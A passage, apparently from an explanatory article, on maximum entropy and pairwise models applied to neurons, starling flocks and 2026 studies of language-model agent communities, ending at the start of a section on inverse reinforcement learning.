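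Suppose three neurons each fire in 13% of windows, and each pair fires together in 2.5%. Independent neurons would do so in 1.7%. The eight joint states need seven independent averages to determine their probabilities, and the observer has six. Let $t$ be the probability that all three fire. The averages then give a probability of $0.025-t$ that a particular pair fires without the third, $0.08+t$ that a particular neuron fires alone, and $0.685-t$ that none fires. So $t$ can be anything from 0 to 0.025. The entropy is highest when

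$$p_{111}\,p_{100}\,p_{010}\,p_{001} = p_{000}\,p_{110}\,p_{101}\,p_{011}$$

which gives $t = 0.0066$, three times the value for independent neurons. The observer can now check this prediction against the record, because the triple coincidences were not among the constraints.

### What a coupling means

In this example every bias is −2.06 and every coupling is 0.51. The formula for $P(x)$ gives the odds that one unit is active when the states of all the others are known:

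$$\ln\frac{P(x_i=1\mid\text{others})}{P(x_i=0\mid\text{others})} = h_i+\sum_{j\neq i}J_{ij}x_j$$

A coupling of 0.51 therefore means that, for a given state of the third neuron, a neuron's odds of firing are 1.67 times as high when the other neuron fires as when it is silent. The coupling has no direction, because firing together is a symmetric relation. Even if one neuron excites another and receives nothing back, the model has a single number for the pair. In their review of this research, *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons*, Meshulam and Bialek (2024) see no reason to think that couplings correspond to actual connections between cells.

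The three neurons in the example have no connections. A lamp is on in 10% of windows, and each neuron fires with probability 0.4 when it is on and 0.1 when it is off, regardless of the other two. All three fire in 0.73% of windows, close to the pairwise model's 0.66%. If the observer adds the lamp to the model as a fourth unit, the couplings between the neurons fall to zero, and each neuron has a coupling of 1.79 with the lamp. A coupling therefore depends on what else is in the model, as the robot's multiplier on distance does.

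### Forty cells in a salamander's retina

A 2006 experiment made the pairwise model popular in neuroscience. In *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*, Schneidman, Berry and colleagues recorded 40 ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain, in a salamander's retina. They recorded for about an hour while playing films of natural scenes. Pairs of cells were nearly independent, with 90% of the correlation coefficients between −0.02 and 0.1. Yet ten of the cells fired in the same 20-millisecond window several times a minute, which independent cells would do about once in three weeks.

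The researchers then fitted the pairwise model to 250 groups of ten cells. Ten cells have only 1,024 joint states, few enough to count how often each occurred. One pattern occurred once a minute, but if the cells were independent, it would have occurred once in three years. The pairwise model, whose 55 multipliers were all determined by the 55 measured averages, predicted the rates of the common patterns to within 10%.

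To summarise the fit, Schneidman and colleagues used the *multi-information*, which is the amount by which correlations of every kind lower the entropy below that of independent cells. The share that the pairwise model captures is

$$\frac{H_{\text{independent}}-H_{\text{pairwise}}}{H_{\text{independent}}-H_{\text{true}}}$$

The share was about 90% for the salamander cells, and similar for guinea pig retinas and for cortical neurons grown in a dish. It is almost 99% for the three neurons and the lamp, so a high share is not evidence that the units influence one another.

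To test whether the film alone could explain the correlations, the researchers used a model in which each cell responds to the film independently, with a firing rate that varies from moment to moment. Although this model had about 10,000 parameters, it captured less of the multi-information than the pairwise model in 232 of the 250 groups. This is evidence against the film being the only cause of the correlations, but it doesn't rule out shared inputs inside the retina, where one internal neuron can drive many ganglion cells.

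The couplings also differed from the correlations. One pair of cells had almost no coupling but a clear correlation, 0.11, because both were strongly coupled to a third cell. Another pair had a positive coupling but no visible correlation, because a third cell was positively coupled to one and negatively to the other, which cancelled the effect of the pair's own coupling.

### Is success guaranteed in small groups?

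In these recordings, the multi-information grew with the square of the number of cells, while the entropy of independent cells grows only in proportion to their number. Schneidman and colleagues calculated that the two would become equal at about 200 cells, roughly the number in a correlated patch of retina. They concluded that a patch of this size must be very strongly ordered, though they didn't expect its cells to freeze into a single pattern.

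Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2008), in *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems*, objected that groups this small cannot support such extrapolations. Suppose each of $N$ neurons fires with probability $p$ in a window, so that $Np$ of them fire on average. If $Np$ is much less than one, three neurons hardly ever fire together, and a model that gets the singles and pairs right has little left to get wrong. The multi-information is then proportional to about $N^2p^2$, and the part the pairwise model misses to about $N^3p^3$. The share it misses is therefore

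$$\text{share missed}\approx c\,(N-2)\,p$$

where $c$ depends on the correlations but not on $N$ or $p$. When $Np$ is small, this holds whatever the true distribution is, so a good fit says almost nothing about larger groups. The behaviour can change once $N$ passes about $1/p$. Roudi and colleagues put $Np$ at about 0.35 for the 2006 experiment, which for groups of ten places the change near 29 cells.

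The same formula shows that a researcher can improve the fit just by choosing shorter windows, which lower $p$. But neurons that fire in one short window are more likely to fire in the next, and the pairwise model, which treats windows as independent, ignores more of this dependence as the windows get shorter.

Larger recordings settled part of the dispute. By 2014, researchers could record 160 of the roughly 200 ganglion cells in a small patch of salamander retina. Meshulam and Bialek point out that approximations based on weak correlations fail badly at 15 cells in this retina, so the regime that Roudi and colleagues described does not fully explain the success of the full pairwise model. However, at 40 cells, the pairwise model's prediction of how often all the cells are silent was wrong by a few per cent, far more than the measurement error, and the discrepancies grew with the number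 of cells.

The researchers fixed most of this by also constraining how often exactly $K$ cells fire together, for every $K$. For a group of 100 cells, this adds only about 100 constraints to the existing 5,050. The extended model predicted the group's 160,000 or so triplet correlations with small errors, though still about three times the measurement errors. In groups of 120, the model used the activity of the other cells to predict when a cell would fire, with no information about the film. For the average cell, the predicted firing rate over time correlated with the measured rate at about 0.8.

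The extrapolation was too steep. If the 2006 trend had continued, correlations would have removed about 60% of the independent entropy at 120 cells, but in the later models the reduction in large groups was about 25%.

A stronger reply comes from a study of the mouse hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation and memory. Researchers selected 150 groups of 100 cells from recordings of more than 1,000 neurons in each of three mice. Some groups contained nearly all the cells within 0.07 millimetres of a starting point, and others were scattered over circles up to 0.22 millimetres in radius. They chose the cells so that the distribution of pair correlations was almost the same in every group. The ordinary pairwise model predicted most triplet correlations to within measurement error in the compact groups, but in the most scattered groups it failed even to predict how often three cells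 fired at once.

The groups had similar pair statistics, so those statistics cannot guarantee success. One plausible explanation for the failures is that the scattered groups leave out many of the neurons that affect the recorded ones. Leaving out the lamp similarly creates a small three-way dependence that no set of pair couplings can reproduce exactly.

Many neurons in the mouse hippocampus are place cells, each of which fires when the mouse reaches a certain spot. During one of two runs along a virtual track, several place cells stayed silent at their usual spots. A model based only on the mouse's position did not predict this. The pairwise model, which had no information about position, used the activity of the other neurons to predict which cells would stay silent and on which run.

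Meshulam and Bialek describe two studies that compared the maximum entropy model with other models that match the same pairwise correlations. The maximum entropy model had no special advantage when the correlations were chosen at random, but for real retinal neurons it was closer to the data than a typical alternative, and its advantage grew with the number of cells.

### Good fits to networks with no pair interactions

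Dense, strong interactions can produce a good pairwise fit for a different reason. Merchan and Nemenman (2015), in *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models*, start with a simple logical network. Units 1 and 2 are random, and unit 3 is active when exactly one of them is. Any two of these units are independent, so a pairwise model captures no structure, even though units 1 and 2 determine unit 3. If a unit 4 is added that is active when exactly one of units 2 and 3 is, it always equals unit 1. The network now contains two three-way rules and no pair interactions, but a coupling between units 1 and 4 describes one of the rules perfectly.

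Merchan and Nemenman simulated thousands of random networks of 10 to 22 units, in which every interaction involved three or four units at once. The pairwise model fitted worst when the interactions were of moderate strength. When the interactions were dense and strong, the units formed clusters that switched on and off together, and pairwise couplings were enough to describe which units belonged to each cluster. The fit could be nearly exact even though the couplings matched none of the interactions that generated the data.

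The lamp and Merchan and Nemenman's simulations together show that at least two kinds of mechanism without pair interactions can pass the test that the salamander cells passed. Merchan and Nemenman don't claim that their simulations explain the retina, where neurons fire rarely and correlations seldom exceed 0.2, much weaker than the correlations in their well-fitted networks.

### Starlings

In a flock of birds, the neighbours keep changing, so a coupling for each named pair would make little sense. Bialek, Cavagna and colleagues (2011), in *Statistical mechanics for natural flocks of birds*, instead gave every bird the same coupling $J$ with its $n$ nearest neighbours. They used three-dimensional reconstructions of 21 flocking events, with between 122 and 4,268 starlings. If $\mathbf{s}_i$ is an arrow of length one in bird $i$'s direction of flight, then $\mathbf{s}_i\cdot\mathbf{s}_j$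 is the cosine of the angle between two birds' directions. The only constraint is the average of this cosine over neighbouring birds, which gives

$$P \propto \exp\Bigl(\frac J2\sum_i\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{neighbours of }i}\mathbf{s}_i\cdot\mathbf{s}_j\Bigr)$$

For each snapshot, the researchers chose the $n$ that made the observed directions most probable. In one snapshot of 1,246 birds, the best value was 11 neighbours and the average cosine was 0.996, equivalent to an angle of about five degrees. Starlings in a flock fly almost parallel, so the test of the model is whether it predicts their small deviations from the common direction.

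The model used only the alignment of close neighbours, but it correctly predicted how the deviations of two birds are correlated at every distance across the flock. It also predicted that these correlations extend further in larger flocks, and it reproduced the much weaker correlations among four birds. The model took the directions of the birds on the flock's edge as given, so it describes how alignment spreads through a flock but not why the flock turns. It also doesn't refer to anything a starling might gain by flying with the others.

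The fitted number of neighbours stayed about the same in dense and sparse flocks, whereas a fitted radius in metres did not. This supports earlier evidence that a starling responds to a fixed number of birds, however far away they are. But the fitted number, 21 on average, is higher than the number of birds a starling follows. When the researchers applied the method to a simulated flock of 512 birds that followed a known rule, it gave about three times the true number of neighbours. They think this is because moving birds meet new neighbours before the influence of the old ones has faded, so directions spread further than they would through a fixed network. Correcting for this gives 7.8 neighbours, close to the 7.0 found by other methods. The correction depends on the simulation, so the maximum entropy fit alone could not have provided it.

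### Choosing the constraints

Bialek and colleagues describe maximum entropy as the absence of assumptions, but they still had to decide that alignment with near neighbours was the average to match. One way to make this choice is to use the *minimax entropy principle*, in which researchers find the maximum entropy model for each candidate set of constraints, then pick the set whose model has the lowest entropy. Computer vision researchers introduced it more than 25 years ago to model textures such as fur.

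Carcamo, Weaver and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax entropy*, show why this works. Let $p_F$ be the maximum entropy model for a set of constraints $F$. The true distribution has the same constrained averages, so the equation from Gibbs's proof applies:

$$\sum_x p_{\text{true}}(x)\ln\frac{p_{\text{true}}(x)}{p_F(x)} = H(p_F)-H(p_{\text{true}})$$

The left-hand side measures how far the model is from the truth. The true entropy is fixed, so the model with the lowest entropy is the closest. The information that the constraints capture is the drop from the independent model:

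$$I_F = H_{\text{independent}} - H(p_F)$$

Minimising the model's entropy over sets of constraints therefore finds the ones that reduce uncertainty most. Carcamo and colleagues illustrate this with three units that each take the value +1 or −1. The true couplings are 3 between units 1 and 2, −2 between units 2 and 3, and 1 between units 1 and 3. The entropies of the possible models include:

| Correlations the model must match | Entropy (nats) |
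|---|---|
| None | 2.079 |
| Units 1 and 3 | 1.779 |
| Units 2 and 3 | 1.748 |
| Units 1 and 2 | 1.468 |
| Units 1 and 2, units 2 and 3 | 1.136 |
| All three pairs | 1.135 |

The best single correlation captures 65% of the available information, and the best two capture 99.8%, so the third is hardly worth including.

Applied to Wolf's white die, the principle reverses the order in which Jaynes added his two constraints, because the share of threes and fours lowers the entropy by 0.0050 nats and the average roll lowers it by only about 0.0017. But the principle can only rank constraints that someone has proposed, and Jaynes found the share of threes and fours by looking at the errors that remained after he constrained the average. Adding a constraint also never raises the maximum entropy. Without a limit on the number of constraints, the principle would therefore favour including all of them,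 even those that only fit chance fluctuations.

Comparing every possible set of constraints is impossible in a large system, so the usual shortcut is a greedy search, which repeatedly adds whichever constraint lowers the entropy most. This may miss the best set. Carcamo and Lynn (2024), in *Statistical physics of large-scale neural activity with loops*, made such a search practical for about 10,000 neurons by connecting each new neuron to two already in the network. The entropy of such a network can be calculated exactly, without sampling.

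They applied it to 45 recordings of the mouse visual system. Ten thousand neurons have about 50 million pair correlations, and each model used only 20,000 of them, or 0.04%. The selected correlations removed 10.9% of the independent entropy, compared with 0.5% for random networks of the same kind, and captured about six times as much information as correlations between the physically closest neurons. Carcamo and colleagues report 9% for the best networks without loops, which use half as many correlations. These percentages can't be compared with the 90% for the salamander cells, which is a share of the multi-information. Nobody knows the multi-information of 10,000 neurons, so the models may capture most of the structure or only a small part of it.

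Maximum entropy models can also constrain quantities other than pair correlations. For 178 neurons in a monkey's visual cortex, Meshulam and Bialek describe models that constrain how often randomly chosen, weighted sums of the neurons' activity exceed a threshold. With enough of these sums, the models performed as well as the pairwise model that also constrains the number of active cells. Replacing the least useful sums with new random ones gave the same performance with a tenth of the parameters.

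Scans of human brains also allow a compact description. Carcamo and colleagues describe a study of 100 people in which the constraints were covariances between the activity of different brain regions. A well-chosen 10% of the covariances captured more than 90% of the information in the full set, and the resulting model predicted most of the rest. A random 10% captured much less.

Carcamo and Lynn also asked whether the selected correlations reflect real interactions. Thirteen of the mouse populations had been recorded twice, once while the mouse viewed images or moving patterns and once while it viewed a blank screen. The two selected networks shared 12% of their connections, compared with 0.04% expected by chance, and the overlap reached 70 to 85% for the strongest couplings. With only about 4,600 time points per recording, some of the 50 million correlations searched will be large by chance,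 but chance does not explain why the same ones were selected in both recordings. Carcamo and Lynn suggest that direct interactions between neurons may explain the overlap. A shared input that persists when the screen goes blank could also explain it, as the lamp explained the couplings between three unconnected neurons. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to stimulate one neuron and see whether the other responds.

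## Descriptions of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads messages or results and chooses what to do next. Experimenters can rarely stimulate one chosen neuron among thousands, but they can control everything that such an agent reads. They can decide which agents communicate, change a single message, and rerun the same group from the same start. In 2026 several researchers used this control to test whether equations from statistical physics describe such agents. Most assumed the form of the equations instead of deriving it from measured averages, so their formulas resemble the pairwise model of neurons but lack its justification.

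### Opinions in 9,600 communities

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran 9,600 communities of 32 agents for eight rounds each. The agents in each community were copies of one of four language models, and they discussed one question with two possible answers, either a competition mathematics problem or a political statement. Each agent had its own persona, either a short political and personal profile or a worked solution to a different mathematics problem. A fixed network connected the agents by friendly and unfriendly ties. In each round, an agent read its neighbours' latest messages, sorted by type of tie, and voted five times. It then adopted the majority vote as its opinion and wrote a message supporting it.

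Let $s_i$ be +1 or −1 for the opinion of agent $i$, $A_i$ the sum of its friendly neighbours' present opinions and $B_i$ the sum of its unfriendly neighbours'. In the fitted rule, the log-odds that the agent's next opinion is +1 are

$$\ln\frac{P(+1)}{P(-1)}=g_i+(\beta^++\beta_0)\,A_i+(\beta_0-\beta^-)\,B_i$$

This rule is called logistic because its log-odds are a weighted sum. The term $g_i$ is the agent's own leaning on the question, which El and colleagues calculate from a short numerical summary of the persona and the question. The coupling $\beta_0$ measures the effect of having any tie, and $\beta^+$ and $\beta^-$ adjust it for friendly and unfriendly ties. The three couplings contain only two independent numbers, the weight of a friendly neighbour's opinion and the weight of an unfriendly neighbour's.

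El and colleagues compared this rule with four simpler ones. Persistence repeats an agent's current opinion. The interaction-free rule keeps only $g_i$. The mean-field rule replaces the neighbours with the average opinion of the whole community. The one-coupling rule gives friendly and unfriendly neighbours equal and opposite effects. Opinions seldom change, so a rule that copies them would look accurate. The researchers therefore averaged four success rates, for agents that switched to +1, switched to −1, stayed at +1 and stayed at −1. On this measure, copying the current opinion and always giving the same answer both score 50% for the next round. The ranges below cover the four language models on held-out cases:

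| Rule | Political, next round | Political, all rounds from the start | Mathematics, next round | Mathematics, all rounds from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 50% | 59–65% | 50% | 53–62% |
| Interaction-free | 46–60% | 46–60% | 45–59% | 45–59% |
| Mean-field | 54–68% | 57–66% | 65–73% | 56–68% |
| One coupling | 52–76% | 48–67% | 50–68% | 48–60% |
| Three couplings | 75–86% | 67–77% | 76–85% | 61–68% |

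The three-coupling rule scored highest for every model. It also correctly predicted 85 to 98% of GPT-4o-mini's next opinions on three types of network not used to fit it. Its lead in longer forecasts depends on the measure. In six of the eight combinations of model and question type, at least one simple baseline predicted a larger share of opinions correctly over all eight rounds. For Llama-3.1-8B on political statements, always predicting the more common answer was right 87% of the time, compared with 81% for the rule.

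The fitted weights ranged from 0.99 to 3.03 for friendly neighbours and from −0.47 to 0.73 for unfriendly ones. For GPT-4o-mini on mathematics, the couplings were 2.10, 0.75 and 0.93, which give a friendly weight of 3.03 and an unfriendly weight of 0.18. At the lowest friendly weight, a friendly neighbour's switch from −1 to +1 multiplies an agent's odds of answering +1 by about seven. The unfriendly weight was positive in six of the eight cases, so agents moved towards the opinions of neighbours they had been instructed that they tended to disagree with. El and colleagues conclude that unfriendly ties are too weak to keep two camps apart, which would explain why communities often reach consensus.

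In simulations, they also divided the log-odds by an adjustable temperature. At high temperatures opinions are nearly random, and at low temperatures the community settles into a fixed arrangement. The fitted rule was on the low-temperature side of the transition for all four models and both types of question, which agrees with the finding that weakly held opinions became firmer over the rounds.

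A further fit let the couplings depend on whether a neighbour's answer to a mathematics problem was correct. For GPT-4o-mini, friendly neighbours with the correct answer had a coupling of 2.29 and those with the wrong answer had 1.98. El and colleagues interpret this as a stronger pull from correct neighbours. But suppose $n_T$ friendly neighbours are right and $n_F$ are wrong. Their combined push towards the correct answer from these couplings is

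$$2.29\,n_T-1.98\,n_F = 2.135\,(n_T-n_F)+0.155\,(n_T+n_F)$$

The last term depends only on how many friendly neighbours the agent has, whatever they think. Agents that work out the answer themselves as they reconsider the problem could produce the same term, because $g_i$ contains no information about which answer is correct. The fit alone therefore cannot distinguish persuasion by correct neighbours from the agents' own ability.

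### A fitted energy and a derived distribution

El and colleagues obtained the one-coupling rule from an energy function borrowed from the Ising model, in which $J_{ij}$ is 1 for a friendly tie, −1 for an unfriendly one and 0 for no tie:

$$E(s)=-\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}J_{ij}s_is_j-\sum_i g_is_i$$

They call the energy social pressure, assume that individuals would like to minimise it, and describe agents that "stochastically favor lower social pressure". These phrases describe a fitted quantity in terms of goals. A positive coupling means that agents more often adopt the opinions of their friendly neighbours, and the fit would be the same if disagreement were not called pressure. To show that the agents have a goal, a separate test would have to show that assuming one improves prediction.

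The phrase can also mislead about what happens. Suppose two friendly agents disagree, have no leanings of their own and give each other a weight of 3.03. Under the rule, each adopts the other's opinion with probability 0.95. Both update at once, so 91% of the time they swap opinions and still disagree, with the pressure between them at its maximum. El and colleagues acknowledge that simultaneous updates can cause such oscillations, and the second most common type of agent in most of their settings switched sides more than twice.

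The study used maximum likelihood to fit the couplings in an assumed energy. This is not maximum entropy inference, but the two methods would give almost the same numbers, as they did for the robot. The fitted rule reproduces the measured averages of an agent's next opinion times $A_i$ and of its next opinion times $B_i$. The match is slightly inexact because of a small penalty on the numbers that determine $g_i$. Among all rules that match these averages, the logistic one leaves the next opinion most uncertain, given the present opinions. One could therefore derive the rule from measured averages without mentioning pressure. That derivation would not show whether those averages are the right ones to use, and they leave out everything in the messages except which side the sender is on.

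### Agreement without influence

Agents that all agree may have persuaded one another, or they may all have started with the same leaning. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, separated the two on a square grid of up to 1,225 identical agents, each in a state of yes or no. At each step one agent read the states of its four neighbours and answered which state it would like to have. If $k$ is the number of neighbours at yes minus the number at no, the fitted log-odds of a yes are

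$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}=2\,(h+Jk)$$

Here $h$ measures the model's bias towards one answer, and $J$, the coupling, measures its response to each neighbour. De Nobili fitted both to the record of updates for three small open-weight models at many sampling temperatures, which control how random the output is. The bias was much larger than the coupling throughout. Llama-3.1-8B had the strongest coupling, about 0.35 at the lowest temperature, but its bias there was about 2.8. With those values, an agent whose four neighbours all say no still answers yes with probability 0.94. De Nobili calls the result "consensus by shared preference", where the preference is again a fitted tendency to answer yes.

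This study also took its formula from the Ising model, and its results show how the borrowed form can mislead. In the two-dimensional Ising model, the largest fluctuations grow as the width of the grid to the power 1.75, and physicists recognise the transition partly by this exponent. The three language models gave exponents of 1.02, 1.75 and 2.01. Phi-4-mini had the matching exponent, but its coupling was almost zero, so its agents could not have produced the cooperation that causes the transition in a magnet. De Nobili attributes the match to coincidence, because this model's bias disappears over a narrow range of temperatures. He adds that the agents' updates may not correspond to any energy function, and that rewording the prompt can greatly change the balance between bias and coupling.

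Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, assumes a similar formula for groups that debate a choice. If every agent responds equally to all the others, the average opinion $m$ follows

$$m(t+1)=\tanh\bigl[\beta\,(J\,m(t)+h)\bigr]$$

where $\beta$ is the inverse of the noise. Take a slight initial bias, with $\beta h=0.05$. If $\beta J$ is 0.5, the group settles at an average opinion of 0.10, a split of 55% to 45%. If $\beta J$ is 1.5, the same bias leads to 0.88, or 94% to 6%. The change becomes a sharp transition at $\beta J=1$ in a very large group with no bias. Okawa tested this with small groups, including ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents that chose stock portfolios. At low sampling temperatures, a modest initial preference for American shares became a consensus within one or two rounds, while at higher temperatures the groups resisted it.

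The results are consistent with a transition blurred by small numbers. But in Okawa's theory, the noise is the sampling temperature, so the bias and the coupling should fall in the same proportion in every model as the temperature rises. In De Nobili's fits, they fell at different rates in different models.

### Training that reweights an agent's choices

In these studies, researchers chose an exponential form and then looked for numbers to put in it. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, start from a process that should produce the exponential. Post-training adjusts an existing language model so that it earns more reward on particular tasks, and usually penalises it for departing too far from its original behaviour. Suppose an agent is at stage $i$ of a task and goes to stage $j$ with probability $Q_{ij}$ before training and $T_{ij}$ after it. If $R_{ij}$ is the reward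 for that move, training aims to maximise

$$\sum_j T_{ij}R_{ij}-\beta\sum_j T_{ij}\ln\frac{T_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}$$

The solution is

$$T_{ij}=\frac{Q_{ij}\,e^{R_{ij}/\beta}}{Z_i}$$

where $Z_i$ makes the probabilities from stage $i$ add up to one. This is the general maximum entropy formula with the untrained agent as the reference distribution and the reward as the only constrained quantity. In maximum entropy inference an observer measures the average and solves for the multiplier. Here the trainer sets the multiplier, through $\beta$, and the average reward follows.

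Song and Zhu tested the formula on two tasks with Qwen3.5-9B. In one, the agent chose which of eight safety tests to run next on an office assistant. In the other, it chose the next of twelve checkpoints in a heat-conduction problem. They fixed a reward for each destination in advance, did not show it to the agent, and trained the agent for eight rounds. After every round, they put the agent at each stage 4,096 times and counted where it went. Across all rounds, the correlation between the predicted and measured changes in transition probabilities was 0.76 for the safety tests and 0.89 for the physics task.

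To make these predictions, Song and Zhu had to estimate one number per task from the training runs themselves. Ideal training would give $1/\beta=21.3$ after eight rounds, but the effective values were smaller by factors of 3.04 and 3.45. In the safety tests, an extra reward of 0.1 therefore doubled a destination's relative probability, while ideal training would have made it about eight times as high. The formula thus predicts the pattern of the changes better than their size. In further runs with a stronger penalty for departing from the original behaviour, this factor was close to one, and Song and Zhu attribute the shortfall to limited training.

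They also looked for the reward's effects without using the reward. A method from *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025) assigns each state a height, called its potential, so that the agent's moves go downhill as consistently as possible. After the last round, the heights estimated from the transitions alone correlated with those calculated from the known rewards at 0.86 and 0.61. The method returns heights for any agent, even one that cycles repeatedly through the same states, so the heights mean little until someone checks how well they account for the agent's moves.

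Training can work without a good landscape. When Song and Zhu added rewards that depended on the move as well as its destination, training still raised the average reward. But as these rewards grew, the correlation between differences in height and the log ratios of forward to backward moves fell from 0.78 to 0.46. Reading the exponent as a reward is justified in these experiments because Song and Zhu chose the reward before training. An observer who saw only the agent's moves would not know this.

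The same trends appeared, though more weakly, with six rewritten versions of the safety prompts. A smaller Qwen model and Gemma-4-E4B also moved towards the rewarded choices after the same training. But training on the safety tests barely changed behaviour on the physics task, so the reweighting applied to one set of choices and did not give the model a general disposition.

### Populations that jump instead of shifting

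Statistical physics also suggests that a large population might respond smoothly to incentives, in proportion to their strength. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, published predictions and pass marks for this idea before running the experiment. Twenty agents running Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose among 16 positions, numbered from 0 to 15. Position 0 was the target and paid a bonus $\gamma$. A competing reward rose with distance from the target to a peak of $12g$ at position 12. The predicted law was

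$$\text{average distance from the target}\;\propto\;\frac{Vg}{\gamma}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the agents' positions. Qian calls this a mean-field law. It comes from approximating a balance between selection and control, not from maximum entropy, and it applies only while the agents remain spread out. The registered minimum for $V$ was 5.31, a quarter of the value for agents scattered uniformly.

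None of the nine combinations of $g$ and $\gamma$ met that condition. Across 72 runs, the highest variance was 4.85 and the median was zero. In every run where the bonus was larger than the peak of the competing reward, all 20 agents gathered exactly on the target. When the bonus was much smaller than the peak, they gathered on or near the peak. For bonuses between these extremes, the outcome could depend on chance. With $\gamma=6$ and $g=0.7$, seven of the eight runs ended around the peak and the other almost at the target. Two earlier experiments with a much smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model also did not meet the required conditions. In one, noise obscured the measurable effect of the reward. In the other, the agents remained scattered as if they could not read the payoffs.

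Qian concludes that no tested population satisfies the law's assumptions, and describes the law as "retired, not falsified". This conclusion is evidence against assuming that slightly stronger control always gives slightly better behaviour. It is compatible with the Ising-type fits, which also predict that a group at low temperature will settle on one side, and that small early differences can determine which side. The experiment tested one frontier model in groups of 20, with payoffs written in the prompt, so populations with more varied goals might remain spread out.

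### From the next choice to the whole group

The physics-style rules predict an agent's next choice much better than they predict how a particular group will develop. When El and colleagues reran a community with the same personas, question and network, it often ended differently, which limits what any rule could predict from the starting conditions. The rules were better at predicting the share of communities with each outcome (keeping, losing or reversing an initial majority, or starting evenly split and then reaching a majority or not), with an average error of about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for politics.

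In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) analysed 9,455 of the same communities with a different set of predictive models. Adding the neighbours' opinions to the population average improved predictions of an agent's next opinion in all 16 combinations of language model, question type and test. The gain for whole communities was much smaller. On new questions, the error in predicting a community's average opinion fell by about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the networks were also new, the main analysis did not establish an improvement, but a version that included information about personas and questions showed a small one.

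Large errors remained in some cases, such as about 0.49 for Qwen on mathematics. For Llama on political statements with new networks, using the neighbours' opinions made next-step predictions more accurate but increased the group error from 0.42 to 0.53. A model with no interactions had an error of 0.17. Small mistakes can accumulate when a model generates every later opinion itself, and a rule that is better on average for individuals can be worse for the group's average.

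The evidence on larger groups is also mixed. El and colleagues fitted their rule to one network of 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6-sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The rule scored 80 to 82% when predicting agents' next opinions on new questions, but the mean-field rule scored higher over all eight rounds of the mathematics problems (71% against 67%). Itkin ran new experiments with groups of 16 to 128 agents. In the main comparison, knowing the neighbours' opinions gave no clear advantage for the two models with the most data. For one of these models, the training answers to each mathematics question were unanimous, so they could not show which information mattered.

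*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) predicted group behaviour without assuming an energy function or an exponential form. Its 1,000 agents, all running Mistral 7B, decided whether to share a political post after reading how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. Baumann and Starnini asked the model 200 times about each combination of post, number of accounts followed and number that had shared. They put the measured probabilities into a standard theory of how behaviour spreads through networks, which correctly predicted how far the posts spread and how many initial sharers each one needed to reach half the agents. They had expected this agreement because the agents had no memory and knew nothing else that could affect their decisions.

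The predictions failed when Baumann and Starnini left out how many accounts an agent followed. An agent almost never shared a post that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared, but when 20 of 100 had shared it, the same fraction, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. For a network with a few very well-connected agents, a model with one average response for all agents predicted that posts would spread widely from almost no initial sharers. In fact, 4 to 13% of the agents had to share a post first. The wording of the post mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of three contacts had shared the post, agents shared one on gun rights 82% of the time and each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time. De Nobili's coupling for the same language model was measured with four neighbours and one prompt, so it can't be relied on to predict how the model would respond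 to forty neighbours or to another question.

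## Inverse reinforcement learning: the same mathematics with a goal added

A coupling fitted to an agent's behaviour in one setting may not predict what the agent does in another. One possible remedy is to assume that the agent has a goal that stays the same when its surroundings change. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the search for a reward function that explains observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer chooses the reward and a program learns by trial and error how to obtain it. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the maximum entropy form of inverse reinforcement learning as the most popular.

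### A reward of zero explains everything

Suppose a taxi driver can reach the station in 20 minutes by highway or 23 by side streets, and takes the highway on 80% of trips. If the reward is minus one for each minute, only the highway is optimal, which leaves the other 20% of trips unexplained. If the reward is always zero, all routes are equally good. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this trivial reward makes any behaviour optimal. Requiring the behaviour to be optimal is therefore too weak a condition to identify the reward. It is also too strict, because an agent that makes mistakes may not be optimal under any more informative reward.

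Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed a way round this in 2004. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features*, such as minutes driven or left turns made. These features are the functions $f_k$ of maximum entropy inference. If $f_\zeta$ lists the feature totals for a path $\zeta$, and $\theta$ lists the weights, the reward for the path is $\theta\cdot f_\zeta$. The average reward then depends only on the weights and the average features, so an imitator who matches the driver's average features earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are. This guarantee fails if the driver cares about something that isn't on the list of features.

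With more than two routes, many different mixtures can have the same average features. Ziebart and colleagues chose the mixture with the highest entropy, which gives

$$P(\zeta)=\frac{e^{\,\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

This is the maximum caliber formula with a uniform reference distribution over the possible paths, and $\theta$ is the list of multipliers with their signs reversed. The new step is to read the multipliers as reward weights. For the taxi driver, the average time is 20.6 minutes and the multiplier is 0.46 per minute, so each extra minute multiplies a route's probability by 0.63. An observer who reads this as a reward concludes that the driver's reward is −0.46 per minute. A reward of zero no longer fits, because the driver would then take the highway on only half of the trips. Similarly, the multiplier of 0.640 for the robot in three rooms would become a reward of −0.640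 for each metre from its charger.

Ziebart and colleagues contrast this path model with an older, action-based model, in which the probability of each action depends on the best total reward available after it. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-based model gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each, and these probabilities change for the return journey. They regard this as a defect. But the path model's probabilities also depend on how someone draws the map. If the map lists two lanes of one street as separate routes, the street's probability goes up, just as the charger room's probability changed when the observer counted another room as two.

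### Pittsburgh taxis

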